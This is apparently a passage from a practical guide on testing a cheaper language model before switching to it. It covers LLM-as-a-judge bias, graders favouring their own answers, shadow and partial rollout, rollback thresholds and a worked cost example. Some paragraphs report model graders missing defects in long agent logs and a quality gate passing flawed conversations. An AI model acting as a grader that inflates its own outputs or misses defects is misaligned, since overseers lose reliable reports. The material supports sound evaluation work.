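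This happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. One was 4.8 points better, but two model graders scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points below the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that adjusting the score of a coding agent's new version with the grader's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Verint assumed that its grader's error rates were the same for every model. Giving the grader the source documents makes that assumption safer, but Li's results are a good reason to check it.

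Model graders also favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher, on average, than the other graders did. A trial that includes GPT-6 Luna should therefore use a different grader.

Long conversations are harder to grade. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found model graders reliable on simple checks, such as whether an agent had read a certain file, but weak when they had to follow its actions through a long log. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people confirmed 23 defects in them. The model grader often detected such problems, but its form had no category for them, and the gate didn't use its scores.

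A company should base its decision on grading by programs and people. A model grader can help sort results for review, though it may not save much human work. Li found that when 80 tasks were graded by hand, adding the model grader's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

### Moving live traffic

The next step is to run V4.1 Flash beside the live system. The company sends it a copy of each request, and nobody outside the trial sees its answers. This shows how much of the input is actually cached, how fast the model runs during office hours and which kinds of request the sample missed. An agent that can send emails or change records needs dummy versions of the tools it uses to do so. The dummies can't always return realistic results, so this kind of trial works better for single answers than for long agent tasks.

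The company can then send the model a small share of real traffic, perhaps 5%. It should assign whole conversations at random, because switching models partway through a conversation loses the cache and makes errors hard to trace. Anthropic notes that live comparisons take days or weeks to produce a clear result, and that problems reach users before the company knows about them.

The company needs to write down the conditions for going back before the first live request. One might be any payment to the wrong account. Another might be too many corrections. If staff now correct 15% of results, the company could go back if 24 or more of the first 100 need correction. This rule would raise a false alarm about one time in 30 if the true correction rate were 16.5%, and would catch the problem 92% of the time if the rate were 30%.

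Rare errors can go undetected in both the trial and the first weeks of live use. If 400 tasks produce no serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%. At 20,000 tasks a month, that would mean up to about 150 serious errors a month. Spending limits and human approval protect against such errors much better than a larger sample would.

### When the weights change

Because API customers can't pin a version of V4.1 Flash, a company should keep the connection to its previous model working and store every output from the trial with its grade.

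When new weights arrive, the company reruns the held-back tasks and compares each result with the stored one. People should grade the new outputs, with some old ones mixed in to check that the graders' standards haven't shifted. Li's findings give the company reason not to trust a model grader that it has checked only on the old version.

Smaller weekly runs can detect changes, but the company first needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If two runs of the same weights differ on 12 of 100 tasks, a difference of 13 the following week is no cause for alarm.

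The held-back tasks gradually become a less reliable test as staff adjust prompts in response to the results. Replacing some with recent work after each round helps, as long as enough old tasks remain to compare results between rounds.

### A worked case

All the figures in this example are invented. A wholesaler receives 20,000 emails a month from customers who want to change an order. An agent reads each email, finds the order and updates it. The current model costs $0.45 per task in tokens, and each failure takes staff eight minutes to fix, at a cost of $8. Both cheaper models cost $0.05 per task. Switching to either saves $0.40 per task, which is 5% of the cost of fixing a failure, so the acceptable margin is 5 points.

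The wholesaler collects 500 tasks, uses 100 to adjust its prompts and keeps the other 400 for the test. It runs each of the 400 only once per model because people have to grade each result.

| | Current model | V4.1 Flash | Other low-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable results out of 400 | 340 | 334 | 322 |
| Tasks that only the current model completed | – | 33 | 42 |
| Tasks that only the cheaper model completed | – | 27 | 24 |
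| Difference in points | – | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Lower limit in points | – | −4.7 | −7.8 |
| Expected saving per month | – | $5,600 | $800 |

V4.1 Flash passes and the other model doesn't. The expected saving for V4.1 Flash is

20,000 × ($0.40 − 0.015 × $8) = $5,600 a month.

At the lower limit, it would still save about $500. The other model could cost the wholesaler about $4,500 a month more than it saves.

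The result is close. At 97.5% confidence instead of 95%, a reasonable precaution when testing two candidates, the lower limit for V4.1 Flash is −5.3 points, so the model fails. The wholesaler therefore doesn't switch all its traffic at once. It runs the model beside the live system for a week, for about $230 in tokens, then sends it 5% of the emails for a month.

Staff correct 18 of the first 100 results, below the limit of 24, and 171 of the first 1,000. The current model's correction rate over the same month is 15%, so V4.1 Flash is 2.1 points worse. The lower limit on the difference is −4.1 points, so V4.1 Flash passes again on fresh tasks. The wholesaler raises V4.1 Flash's share of its traffic to 25%, then 50%, then 100%, and keeps the old model available for three months.

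### When a trial costs more than it saves

Some companies will object that a trial costs more than the cheap model could ever save them. The wholesaler's trial costs $7,235, which is more than a month's expected saving. Preparing 500 tasks at three minutes each costs $1,500, and grading 1,500 results at the same speed costs $4,500. Two days of set-up cost $960, and the tokens cost $275.

Before it starts, a company can estimate whether the trial is worthwhile. It pays if

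q × g × A × m > T,

where q is the chance that the trial changes the company's choice, g the gain per task if it does, A the number of tasks per month, m the number of months the result stays useful and T the cost of the trial. With q = 0.5, g = $0.28 and m = 3, the trial pays above about 17,000 tasks a month. The wholesaler is only just over that line. If programs could grade nine results in ten, the cost would fall to $3,185 and the threshold to about 7,600 tasks.

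New weights can shorten m, but repeating the trial costs less than the first trial because the tasks already exist. Grading 400 new results and paying for the tokens costs about $1,220.

The objection is right more often when the choice is between two low-cost models. Their token prices hardly differ, so the gain has to come from quality. If one model's success rate is 3 percentage points higher and a failure costs $8, choosing it saves $0.24 per task. Detecting that difference takes 1,300 tasks, which cost $11,700 to prepare and grade for both models. With the same q and m, the trial pays for itself only above 32,500 tasks a month. A company with fewer tasks can pick either model, provided both pass the compatibility checks and neither makes serious mistakes.

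At 2,000 tasks a month, the wholesaler's trial would be worth at most $840. A company of that size should spend about a day on the compatibility checks and on reading 30 results from each model. With 30 tasks, it would reliably notice only gaps of about 20 points or more, so it should start with a small share of live traffic and a written rule for when to switch back.
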